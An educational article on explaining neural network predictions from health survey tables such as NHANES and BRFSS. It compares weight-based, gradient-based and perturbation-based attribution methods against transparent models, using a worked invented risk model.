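# Interpreting Neural Network Predictions on Epidemiological Tables: Post-Hoc Explanations and Transparent Models

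## Health survey tables, neural networks and two ways of understanding a prediction

Epidemiologists study who falls ill in a population and why. Much of their evidence comes in tables, with one row per person and one column per survey answer or clinical measurement. A common task is to predict from the other columns whether a person has a given disease. The standard tool is logistic regression, which produces a short list of coefficients that a reader can interpret one by one. A neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of simple units, can make the same prediction and also capture curved relationships and combined effects that the analyst did not specify. But it may have thousands of parameters, which nobody can interpret one by one. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, list this loss of interpretability among the drawbacks of flexible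 models, and add that prediction methods do not by themselves help in understanding diseases or identifying risk factors.

Some researchers train a neural network as usual and then describe it with a second procedure, such as SHAP, LIME or integrated gradients, all of which score how much each variable contributed to a prediction. Others fit a model whose structure a person can read. Choosing between these approaches requires some knowledge of the data, what a network computes, and what the reader wants to find out.

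### What is in the table

Two American surveys make good examples. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is the more thorough. Its staff interview people at home, then examine them in a mobile centre and test their blood and urine, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)*. The federal Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion's *National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)* lists 9,254 people interviewed and 8,704 examined in the 2017–2018 round. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a telephone survey, is much larger but less thorough, with more than 400,000 adult interviews a year, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *About BRFSS*. Respondents report everything themselves, so a "yes" in the heart attack column means that the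 person remembers being told they had one. BRFSS therefore cannot pick up conditions that no doctor has diagnosed, as NHANES can.

Health survey tables have several kinds of columns. In the Louisiana Department of Health's *Louisiana 2024 Codebook Report* (2025), which covers the state's 4,547 BRFSS respondents, general health is ordered from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), but the employment codes are only labels, such as 3 for out of work for a year or more, 6 for student and 7 for retired. A model that read these codes as quantities would treat "student" as twice "out of work for a year or more". Analysts therefore use one-hot coding, which replaces the column with a yes/no column for each category. True quantities also need care, because the file stores a height of five feet eleven as 511 and six feet as 600, which turns a one-inch difference into 89 units.

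Numeric codes for missing answers can be mistaken for real values. For the number of days in the past month when physical health was not good, the national file of the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System uses 1 to 30 for the days, 88 for none, 77 for "don't know" and 99 for a refusal. The *LLCP 2023 Codebook Report* (2024) shows an 88 for nearly three in five of the 433,323 respondents, and an analyst who forgets to recode it will treat people with no days of poor health as having 88. NHANES uses repeated 7s for a refusal and repeated 9s for "don't know", the reverse of the national file, according to CDC's *General Information about NHANES Documentation Files*. A blank record there means that an eligible person did not take part in that component.

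Some gaps come from the design of the questionnaire. BRFSS supported 32 optional modules in 2023 and let each state choose among them, according to the *BRFSS 2023 Weighting Documentation and Comparability Technical Documentation*, so the columns for a module are empty for every state that skipped it. Other gaps come from questions that people can't or won't answer. In Louisiana, about 18% of those asked did not know or would not give their household income. The simplest remedy is to keep only complete rows, as Zivich and Naimi (2024) did with NHANES in *A primer on neural networks*, leaving 5,092 adults. Dropping incomplete rows also affects whom the model describes, because people who refuse the income question may well differ from those who answer it.

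A blank cell can also reveal the outcome. Interviewers ask for the age at diabetes diagnosis only if the respondent reports having diabetes. In Louisiana, 802 people reported having it, and exactly 802 have an entry in the age-at-diagnosis column. A network given that column can predict diabetes just from whether the cell is empty. This is target leakage, the use of predictors that are consequences of the outcome, and it makes a model look far more accurate than it would be for people whose status is still unknown.

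Many columns overlap in content. People who rate their own health as poor often also report many bad days and trouble climbing stairs, and older people are more likely to be both retired and hypertensive. When columns are correlated, two networks can reach similar accuracy while relying on different columns, which makes any ranking of variables by importance less reliable.

The disease is usually rare. About 6.5% of the Louisiana respondents reported a heart attack, so a model that predicts "no" for everyone is right about 93% of the time. Researchers therefore tend to report the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with the disease above a randomly chosen person without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

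Finally, the rows have different survey weights. A survey weight is the number of people in the population that one respondent stands for. NHANES deliberately oversamples some groups, so statisticians start from the inverse of each person's probability of selection, then adjust for non-response and known population totals. For BRFSS, CDC uses raking, which adjusts the weights repeatedly until the weighted sample matches each state's population on age, education, marital status and several other characteristics. Alaska supplies 1.28% of the 2023 rows but 0.22% of the weighted total, while California supplies 2.76% of the rows and 12.18% of the weighted total, so an average Californian respondent stands for about 26 times as many people as an average Alaskan one. Within Louisiana, people aged 65 and over make up 35% of the rows but 23% of the weighted sample, and weighting lowers the share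 reporting a heart attack from 6.5% to 5.1%.

A network trained on unweighted rows learns mostly from the people who responded to the survey, and an explanation averaged over those rows also describes mostly those people. The National Center for Health Statistics (2026) warns that unweighted NHANES results do not generalise to the US population, and that analysts who ignore the sample's clustering in a few selected areas will overstate their precision. It published this guidance amid concern about a surge of low-quality NHANES papers, which it links to free data and new AI tools.

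### From a regression to a network

Let p be the probability that a person has the disease, and x₁ to xₘ the person's values in the m input columns. Logistic regression works on the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and adds up one term per column:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ

If x₁ rises by one unit and the other variables stay fixed, the log-odds rise by b₁, whatever the values of those other variables. Adding b₁ to a logarithm multiplies the quantity inside it by exp(b₁), so the odds p/(1 − p) grow by that factor, called the odds ratio, for everybody. A coefficient of 0.8 gives an odds ratio of exp(0.8), or about 2.2. The change in risk, however, depends on the person's starting risk. The same coefficient raises a risk of 1.8% to 3.9%, and a risk of 50% to 69%.

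It is easy to forget to exponentiate a coefficient before reading it as an odds ratio. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* that standardized coefficients "can be interpreted as odds ratios", but a coefficient of 0 means no association, which corresponds to an odds ratio of exp(0) = 1, not 0.

A network with one hidden layer puts an intermediate step between the columns and the log-odds. Each of its K hidden units forms its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a bent function g, the activation:

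hₖ = g(cₖ + wₖ₁x₁ + … + wₖₘxₘ), for k = 1 to K

log(p / (1 − p)) = v₀ + v₁h₁ + … + v_K h_K

Zivich and Naimi suggest thinking of each unit as a small regression whose output feeds the next one. With no hidden layer, the network is a regression. When they predicted HDL cholesterol from age, gender, weight and height, a one-layer network gave the same coefficients as an ordinary linear model. Hidden layers allow a network to approximate almost any smooth function, but they improved these predictions little. A network with one hidden layer, fitted in Python from two different random starting points, did no better than the linear model either time. A network with two hidden layers reduced the loss, the measure of error that fitting is meant to minimise, by only about 2%. Zivich and Naimi caution that gains over regression are less likely in small samples.

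In the network, raising x₁ by one unit changes the sum inside every hidden unit. How much each unit's output then changes depends on where that sum falls on the curve of g, and therefore on all the person's other values. The weights v₁ to v_K then scale and combine the results, so no single w or v determines the change in log-odds. The weights are also not unique. Zivich and Naimi point out that if two hidden units swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's loss does not change.

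*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes tabular foundation models, a newer kind of network for tables that is pretrained on many tables and then classifies a new dataset without training on it, using the labelled rows as context. The best-known, TabPFN, was pretrained entirely on synthetic tables, and its weights do not change when it is applied to a new table, according to *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026).

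### The example risk model

Real networks are too large to check by hand, so it helps to have one small function on which every method can run. The example risk model is invented; its numbers come from no study. Suppose a network has learned to predict some disease from three yes/no inputs: A (aged 60 or over), S (smoker) and H (high blood pressure). Suppose also that what it computes is

log-odds = −4 + 1.5A + 0.8S + 0.5H + 0.6AS

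The last term is an interaction, an effect of one variable that depends on the value of another. It adds 0.6 only for people who are both older and smokers. In the invented population 40% are 60 or over, and 20% smoke regardless of age or blood pressure. High blood pressure follows age: 60% of the older group have it and 20% of the younger. That gives A and H a correlation of about 0.41. There are only eight kinds of person:

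| A | S | H | Share of population | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 38.4% | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 9.6% | −3.5 | 2.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 9.6% | −3.2 | 3.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.4% | −2.7 | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12.8% | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 19.2% | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.2% | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.8% | −0.6 | 35.4% |

The average risk is 7.3%. Even in this short formula, the odds ratio for smoking depends on age because of the interaction. It is exp(0.8), about 2.2, below age 60 and exp(1.4), about 4.1, from age 60 on.

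The example also shows how little a network's weights reveal. Let r be the rectified linear unit, a common activation that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For yes/no inputs, r(A + S − 1) equals 1 for older smokers and 0 for everyone else, so a network with four hidden units can produce every risk in the table:

log-odds = −4 + 1.5r(A) + 0.8r(S) + 0.5r(H) + 0.6r(A + S − 1)

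So can this one:

log-odds = −4 + 1.5r(A) + 1.4r(S) + 0.5r(H) − 0.6r(S − A)

The two networks agree for all eight kinds of person and would disagree only for inputs that no person can have, such as a value of one half for both A and S. Yet the unit for smoking has an outgoing weight of 0.8 in one network and 1.4 in the other, and the unit that combines age and smoking raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other. Multiplying everything that goes into that combined unit by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten would also leave every prediction unchanged. A reader who exponentiated one of these weights might get a correct odds ratio for one age group, but could not tell which age group it was.

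### Two ways to understand a prediction

A post-hoc explanation is a description of a trained model that a separate procedure produces after training. Some of these procedures use the network's weights and gradients, while others only change its inputs and observe the output. A model is intrinsically transparent if its own parameters or curves show exactly how it computes each prediction. Logistic regression has this property, as do additive models, which sum one curve per variable. A transparent model can still be hard to understand, as a regression on 300 correlated columns is. Terminology varies between authors. Padmanabhan and colleagues reserve "interpretability" for a model's overall logic and "explainability" for the rationale behind an individual prediction.

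A local explanation describes one person's prediction, and a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over the whole dataset. A global summary can be correct without matching any individual. In the example risk model, smoking adds 0.8 to a younger person's log-odds and 1.4 to an older person's. The population average is 1.04, which applies to neither group.

Local explanations are often attributions, numbers that give each input variable's share in one prediction. These shares divide up a difference between predictions, so the method needs either a baseline, which is a reference input to compare the person with, or a background sample, which is a set of reference people. For example, the log-odds for the older smoker with high blood pressure and for someone who has none of the three differ by 3.4. Age accounts for 1.5 of that, smoking for 0.8 and blood pressure for 0.5, and the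 remaining 0.6 belongs to age and smoking jointly. The model doesn't determine how to divide the 0.6. SHAP divides it by a fixed rule, and another rule would give different attributions for the same prediction.

An explanation can mislead readers without their noticing, because its faithfulness, or how accurately it describes what the model computes, is separate from its plausibility, or how reasonable it looks to a reader. A faithful explanation describes the model accurately even if the model is wrong about the world. For the network that predicts diabetes by checking for an empty age-at-diagnosis cell, an explanation based on body weight and age would satisfy most physicians but be false. A faithful explanation would point to the empty cell, which looks like a mistake in the explanation but is the most useful thing anyone could learn about that model. A transparent model avoids the risk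 of an unfaithful explanation because it needs no separate description, but it can be just as mistaken about disease.

### Three questions for an explanation

People ask for explanations of disease models to answer at least three questions, and the answers can differ even when every calculation is correct. High blood pressure in the example risk model illustrates this.

One way to understand a prediction is to know what the model computes. For example, the model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for everyone with high blood pressure, which is an odds ratio of about 1.6. Anyone with access to the model's function can check this. Faithfulness concerns whether an explanation describes this computation correctly.

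If the disease occurs at the rates in the table, 12.3% of people with high blood pressure have it, compared with 4.4% of everyone else, which is an odds ratio of about 3.0. This is nearly twice the figure from the model, because people with high blood pressure are mostly older and the comparison also picks up the effect of age. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one compares people of the same age and smoking status. An explanation can also differ from the pattern in the data because of which variables the network uses. A network might ignore blood pressure and use age as a proxy for it, with little loss of accuracy. A faithful explanation of that network would give blood pressure an attribution of zero, and a reader who took this as a finding about the population would wrongly conclude that blood pressure and the disease are unrelated.

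Neither odds ratio shows whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would prevent the disease. Kidney disease, for example, could be raising both the blood pressure and the risk, and the table has no column for it. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore treat their explanations of a model fitted to heart disease records as descriptions of learned associations, not of causes. They also cite a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues published in 2015, in which a risk model had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to suffer complications. The records did contain this association, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would have shown asthma as protective.

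## Explanations read from a network's weights and gradients

When a network has only two inputs, an analyst can draw everything it computes. Duh, Walker and Ayanian (1998) did this with data from a case-control study, which compares people with and without a disease. Their only inputs were two strong determinants of case status, so every possible person was a point on a plane. They mapped how networks with zero, three and five hidden units divided that plane. Three hidden units could not fully separate the cases from the controls. They thought five might be the best number, but at the risk of overfitting, or learning chance features of the sample. The larger networks were very effective at marking out regions of uniform risk. But Duh and colleagues guessed that networks would do badly on problems that involve distinct effects of distinguishable predictors, and much of risk-factor epidemiology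 consists of such problems.

Plotting a network's predictions becomes impractical as the table gains columns. Thirty inputs make 435 pairs, and each plot of a pair requires fixed values for the other 28 inputs. If the network has learned interactions between the plotted inputs and the others, the plot changes with those values. Listing every prediction is also impractical, because thirty yes/no columns allow more than a billion combinations of values.

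The number of weights also grows quickly. Landsittel, Gardner and Arena (1998), in *Identifying Populations at High Risk for Occupational Back Injury with Neutral Networks*, count 61 parameters in a network with four inputs and ten hidden units. When they simulated injuries with non-linear risks, such networks correctly classified 85% of the workers in the training data but only 67% of new ones, so some of what the networks had learned was noise. A simple logistic regression correctly classified 74% of the workers in the training data and 71% of new ones.

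### Adding up the weights

The oldest shortcut condenses all the weights into one score per input. G. David Garson proposed a version in 1991 that Zhang, Beck and colleagues, in *Opening the black box of neural networks*, later recommended to clinical researchers. As before, let wₖᵢ be the weight from input i to hidden unit k, and vₖ the weight from that unit to the output. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, multiply the two weights along each route, work out each input's share within each hidden unit, and average the shares over the K units:

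Garsonᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ |wₖᵢvₖ| / (|wₖ₁vₖ| + … + |wₖₘvₖ|)

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, favour a simpler score that keeps the signs:

Oldenᵢ = w₁ᵢv₁ + w₂ᵢv₂ + … + w_Kᵢv_K

The signs matter when an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another. Take a network with two hidden units, where r is again the rectified linear unit:

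log-odds = r(2x₁ + 3x₂) − r(2x₁ + x₂)

If neither input is ever negative, the two x₁ terms cancel and the log-odds are 2x₂. Garson's formula gives x₁ shares of 2/5 and 2/3 in the two units, which average to 53%, compared with 47% for x₂. It therefore ranks x₁, which has no effect on any prediction, above x₂. Olden's products sum to 2 − 2 = 0 for x₁ and 3 − 1 = 2 for x₂, matching their coefficients in the log-odds.

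In this form, Garson's formula also counts every hidden unit equally, however little the unit affects the output, because the outgoing weight vₖ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. For the four-unit networks in the previous section, which reproduce the example risk model, the shares are 37.5% for age, 37.5% for smoking and 25% for blood pressure. If an analyst replaces the blood pressure unit with two identical units of half the strength, no prediction changes, but blood pressure becomes the most important variable, with 40%.

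Olden's products can also mislead. In the first of those four-unit networks, they are 2.1 for age, 1.4 for smoking and 0.5 for blood pressure. In the second, which gives the same risk to all eight kinds of person, the product for smoking is 0.8. Swapping hidden units, as Zivich and Naimi describe, does not change either score, because both sum over units. But neither accounts for where each unit sits on its activation curve.

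Simulations have not settled whether Olden's or Garson's score is better. Olden and colleagues generated data with known relationships and compared the true and estimated rankings of the variables. Average similarity was 0.92 for their products and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods, with Garson's algorithm lowest. In *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, Fischer (2015) criticised the design of most earlier comparisons and found Garson's method preferable in every simulated sample.

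An experiment by Kingston and colleagues gives reason to distrust both. They simulated a series that depends on three of its own past values, with weights of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5. A network with those three inputs and no hidden units had an error of 0.544, and one with fifteen inputs and two hidden units had an error of 0.542. Plots of their outputs almost coincided. But in the larger network, the biggest connection-weight products, about 3.5 each, belonged to two inputs that play no part in the series. As a remedy, they shuffled the outcome, retrained the network many times, and kept an input only if its product exceeded 95% of those from the shuffled data. This recovered the three correct inputs, but it requires a great deal of retraining. The formulas also assume a single hidden layer, as does an importance function in R-universe's *Package 'NeuralNetTools'*.

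### The gradient at one person

Gradients describe the function that the weights produce together, so they apply to networks of any depth. If F is the log-odds the network outputs, the gradient for variable i, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the slope of F when that variable changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training software already computes slopes of the error with respect to the weights, and it can compute slopes of the output with respect to the inputs in the same way.

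In the example risk model, the gradient for age is 1.5 + 0.6S, for smoking 0.8 + 0.6A, and for blood pressure 0.5. For the person with all three factors, they are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.5. These gradients measure how sensitive the model's output is to each factor, not how much each factor contributed to it. In a logistic regression, the gradient is the coefficient and is the same for everyone, so it cannot show that smoking raised one person's prediction and not another's.

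Multiplying each gradient by the person's value for that input gives an attribution called gradient times input. Koenen and Wright (2023) derive it in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* as a linear approximation taken at the person's values and extended to an input of all zeros. Because the values here are all 1, the attributions are again 2.1, 1.4 and 0.5. They sum to 4.0, but this person's log-odds are only 3.4 higher than those of someone with none of the factors. The extra 0.6 arises because the interaction is counted twice, once in full for age and once in full for smoking.

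Gradient times input makes a worse error where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives x an attribution of zero even though x alone produced the output. This flattening is called saturation. A network might learn that risk climbs with blood pressure and then levels off, and the patients with the highest readings would then get a blood pressure attribution of zero.

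### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the person x. Their method, integrated gradients, follows the straight line between the two. Let α run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the person. The attribution to variable i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A variable's attribution is its change from the baseline multiplied by the average gradient along the line. For the person with all three factors and an all-zero baseline, the point at α is (α, α, α). The gradients there are 1.5 + 0.6α for age, 0.8 + 0.6α for smoking and 0.5 for blood pressure. Since each variable changes by 1 and α averages one half, the attributions are 1.8, 1.1 and 0.5.

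The integrated gradients sum to exactly 3.4 because they always add up to F(x) − F(x′), provided that F is continuous and has gradients almost everywhere. This property is called completeness. It also holds on the probability scale, where the same calculation divides the rise in risk from 1.8% to 35.4% into about 17.7 percentage points for age, 11.3 for smoking and 4.6 for blood pressure.

Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, and they advise developers to check the sum. In the example, their formula with 20 points gives attributions of 1.815, 1.115 and 0.5, which add up to 3.43.

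Other paths from the same baseline to the same person also satisfy completeness, but they can split the total differently. If age changes first and smoking second, age gets 1.5 and smoking 1.4. In the opposite order, age gets 2.1 and smoking 0.8. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it gives equal credit to two variables that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. They also presented it as the only path method with this property, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and supply other sets of axioms that only this method satisfies. An analyst who accepts those axioms has a reason to divide equally the 0.6 that shifts between age and smoking when the order changes.

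### Passing the prediction back through the layers

DeepLIFT compares the person with a reference input too, but needs only one backward pass through the network. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the reference through the network and record how far each unit's value for the person differs from its value for the reference. They write Δ for such a difference and require the contributions C to add up:

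C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₘ = Δoutput

Dividing an input's contribution C by the input's difference Δx gives a multiplier, and multipliers combine from layer to layer as slopes do in the chain rule. The multiplier for a weighted sum is the weight, and the rescale rule sets the multiplier for an activation to the unit's Δ(output)/Δ(input).

In the first four-unit network, the unit r(A + S − 1) has an input of −1 and an output of 0 for the all-zero reference. For the person with all three factors, both are 1. The input changes by 2 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is one half. Age and smoking each get half of the unit's outgoing weight of 0.6, and the totals are 1.8, 1.1 and 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients.

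The second four-unit network has the unit r(S − A) instead, with an outgoing weight of −0.6. Its input is 0 for both the reference and the person, because age and smoking cancel. If the software sets the slope of r at zero to 0, as is usual, the rescale rule passes nothing back through this unit, and the attributions become 1.5 for age and 1.4 for smoking. Shrikumar and colleagues designed another rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It separates the positive and negative changes and averages the effect of adding each one before and after the other. Here it restores the attributions of 1.8 for age and 1.1 for smoking.

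Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the prediction itself and hands it back layer by layer. Under its simplest rule, a unit with relevance Rₖ and total input zₖ = cₖ + wₖ₁x₁ + … + wₖₘxₘ sends input i the amount

(wₖᵢxᵢ / zₖ) × Rₖ

The method first divides the person's log-odds of −0.6 among the first network's four hidden units, which receive 1.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6, and the output's constant, which receives −4. The combined unit has a total input of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so its 0.6 is split into 0.6 for age, 0.6 for smoking and −0.6 for its own constant. Age ends up with 2.1, smoking with 1.4 and blood pressure with 0.5, the same as with gradient times input. Koenen and Wright note that the two methods always agree in networks whose only activations are rectified linear units. The constants receive the rest, so the attributions to the person's characteristics sum to neither the prediction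 nor its difference from a baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that both propagation methods can give different explanations for two networks whose outputs are identical for every input. In one of their examples, two such networks receive the inputs x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the reference is all zeros. DeepLIFT's rescale rule assigns the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other, while integrated gradients assign 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The objection matters for health data because two training runs can produce the same function with different weights. It does not apply to the simplest relevance rule in a rectified linear network, where that rule is equivalent to gradient times input and so depends only on the function.

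In *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records*, Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues (2022) tested layer-wise relevance propagation on synthetic sequences of medical events, having chosen which events raised or lowered the risk. They then predicted *Clostridium difficile* infection from Medicare claims and compared the explanations with risk factors from the literature and from clinicians. Relevance propagation recovered the important events well on a recurrent network, which reads events in order. Networks with too many parameters predicted about as well but gave poorer explanations, possibly because they had learned the wrong events rather than because the method was inaccurate.

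### Yes/no columns, scaling and coding

Researchers developed most of these methods on images, where a pixel can take any brightness between black and white. Smoking status coded as 0 or 1 has no valid values in between, but the straight line from a non-smoker to a smoker passes through every fraction, and the network had no training examples from which to learn what to predict there. One-hot columns also produce unrealistic inputs. An all-zero employment block describes someone who is neither employed, unemployed, retired nor a student, and the midpoint of the line from student to retired describes someone who is half of each.

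Two networks that predict the same risk for every real person can still give different attributions. In the first four-unit network, replace r(A + S − 1) with r(A + 9S − 9). The new unit also equals 1 for older smokers and 0 for everyone else, so all eight risks stay the same. But for the person with all three factors, the gradient for smoking rises from 1.4 to 6.2. Integrated gradients change less, from 1.8 to about 1.56 for age and from 1.1 to 1.34 for smoking. The two networks' predictions differ only at input values that no real person can have, so no amount of survey data could favour one network over the other.

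Scaling also causes arbitrary differences. In the invented population, 20% smoke, so the smoking column has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Standardising the column, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, turns a smoker into 2 and a non-smoker into −0.5. If the network still computes the same risks, the gradient for smoking falls from 1.4 to 0.56. For a smoker, gradient times input falls from 1.4 to 1.12, because zero now represents the column's average instead of a non-smoker.

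The attribution for a yes/no column can depend on which answer is coded as 1. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) reports that DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation give an input of zero an attribution of zero. This holds when the baseline is also zero. If the analyst codes age as "under 60" instead of "60 or over", the older smoker with high blood pressure has a zero in that column, and the integrated-gradients attribution for age drops from 1.8 to 0 even though the prediction stays the same.

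Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, measured how much such choices matter by simulating tables with twelve variables of known effect. They trained networks 200 times per setting and correlated each method's attributions with the true effects. Plain gradients failed as attributions in every setting, and for categorical variables the correlation was sometimes negative. Methods with a zero baseline did worse when numeric columns were unscaled or divided by their largest value, especially if effects were curved, and when categories were coded as 1, 2, 3. Standardising numbers and one-hot encoding categories worked best. Most methods' attributions then correlated strongly with the true effects, although gradient times input and the simplest relevance rule still did poorly on curved effects.

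On a different task in the same study, plain gradients did well at picking out the ten variables that mattered from a set of twenty. They can therefore help screen columns, even though they cannot divide a prediction among them. However, none of the simulated tables had correlated columns or interactions, and most health tables have both.

### Choosing the reference person

Koenen and Wright attribute most of the disagreement between methods to the baselines the methods use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a near-zero prediction and no signal, such as a black image. Health tables have no obvious equivalent, since a body weight of zero is impossible and being under 60 is as much information about a person as being over 60. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Epidemiologists face much the same question when they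 choose the reference category in a regression.

For the older smoker with high blood pressure, integrated gradients give these attributions against three different references:

| Reference | Log-odds of reference | Age | Smoking | Blood pressure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60, non-smoker, normal blood pressure | −4.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| 60 or over, non-smoker, normal blood pressure | −2.5 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
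| Average of every column | −3.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

All three rows are correct, but age is the largest contributor in two of them and contributes nothing in the other. A doctor advising this patient would probably want the comparison with someone of the same age, because the patient cannot change their age. A planner who wants to know why the patient's predicted risk is above average would choose a different comparison. If a chart omits the reference, the reader cannot tell which comparison it shows.

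The column average is a common choice of reference. *ISeeU* (2019), which applies DeepLIFT to a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, describes it as an alternative to a reference based on domain knowledge. In the example, the average person is 40% old, 20% a smoker and 36% hypertensive, which matches nobody in the population. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that a mean baseline can be highly atypical and that a zero baseline is often pathological.

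Experiments on real tables confirm that the choice of baseline matters in practice. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, found that the baseline significantly altered how well attributions discriminated on tabular data, and that researchers still often use the zero vector. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) cites neuroimaging and geoscience studies in which attributions also changed with the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) used attributions on five standard tables for practical tasks, such as detecting whether a model relies on a spurious variable. Integrated gradients with either of two baselines often did little better than guessing, and knowing which baseline to use would have required strong prior knowledge of the data and the model.

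An analyst can avoid depending on a single invented person by repeating the calculation against many real people and averaging the results. The expected gradients method applies this to integrated gradients, and DeepSHAP applies it to DeepLIFT. The analyst must then decide whom to include in this background sample.

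## Explanations made by changing the inputs

Another group of methods alters the records given to a trained network and observes how its predictions change. These methods do not use weights or gradients, so they also work on regressions and random forests (averages of many decision trees), and analysts can use them to compare different kinds of model. The analyst can also change a yes/no column, such as smoking status, directly from 0 to 1 without using intermediate values. But every result depends on which altered records the analyst creates.

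### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on one column. It needs the model, a measure of error and a table of people with known outcomes. Wright and colleagues, who trace the method to Breiman's work on random forests in 2001, recommend using people the model was not trained on. The analyst computes the error, shuffles column j among the people while leaving the other columns in place, and computes the error again:

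PIⱼ = error after shuffling column j − original error

Some analysts report the ratio of the two errors. Wright and colleagues give the example of a random forest that predicts heart disease. Shuffling the number of major vessels visible on fluoroscopy raised its classification error by about 87%.

For the example risk model, suppose that the disease occurs at exactly the predicted rates, and let the error be the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The error before shuffling is 0.0607. In a large sample, shuffling age adds 0.0078, smoking 0.0059 and blood pressure 0.0008. These increases do not show whether a variable raises or lowers the risk. The increases for age and smoking both include the effect of disrupting the interaction between them. The increases also depend on the population as well as the model. If half the population smoked instead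 of a fifth, the increase for smoking would be 0.0092 with no change to the network.

### One curve per person, and the average curve

To see the direction and shape of an effect, the analyst can take one person's record, replace the value in column j with each of a range of values v, and plot the predictions. This is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. If xᵢ,₋ⱼ stands for person i's values in every column except j, the curve is

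ICEᵢ(v) = F(v, xᵢ,₋ⱼ)

Partial dependence is the average of these curves over all n people:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × [F(v, x₁,₋ⱼ) + … + F(v, xₙ,₋ⱼ)]

In the example risk model, each ICE curve for smoking has two points. On the log-odds scale, the curve rises by 1.4 for everyone aged 60 or over and by 0.8 for everyone younger. Partial dependence rises from −3.22 to −2.18, an increase of 1.04, which is the population average and hides the interaction between smoking and age. Individual increases differ more from the average on the probability scale, where they range from 2 to 24 percentage points, while partial dependence rises by about 10 points, from 5.3% to 15.1%.

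Opposite effects can even cancel out in the average. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) considers a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂, each with an average of zero. The partial dependence of x₁ is flat, although x₁ changes the prediction for almost everyone. Plotting the ICE curves alongside the average can reveal these opposite effects. When Wright and colleagues did so for resting blood pressure, the predicted risk of heart disease fell for some patients and rose for others as blood pressure increased from 100.

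### Records that describe nobody

Shuffling and partial dependence both combine one person's value in column j with another person's values in the remaining columns. When columns are correlated, some of the resulting people could not exist. Wright and colleagues point out that computing the partial dependence of heart disease on age at about 70 pairs that age with maximum heart rates that only younger people can reach. In a survey table, shuffling the one-hot column for "retired" on its own makes some people both retired and students, and leaves others with no employment status. Shuffling the age at diabetes diagnosis gives a diagnosis age to people who have never had diabetes.

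The network still returns a prediction for each of these records, but no training data constrained that prediction. Apley simulated this with two nearly equal inputs, x₁ and x₂, and an outcome of x₁ + x₂² plus noise. Networks with ten hidden units, each trained on 200 points, predicted the outcome about as well as the noise allowed, but in many of the 50 repetitions their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. A network's accuracy on real people therefore doesn't guarantee that its partial dependence plots are reliable.

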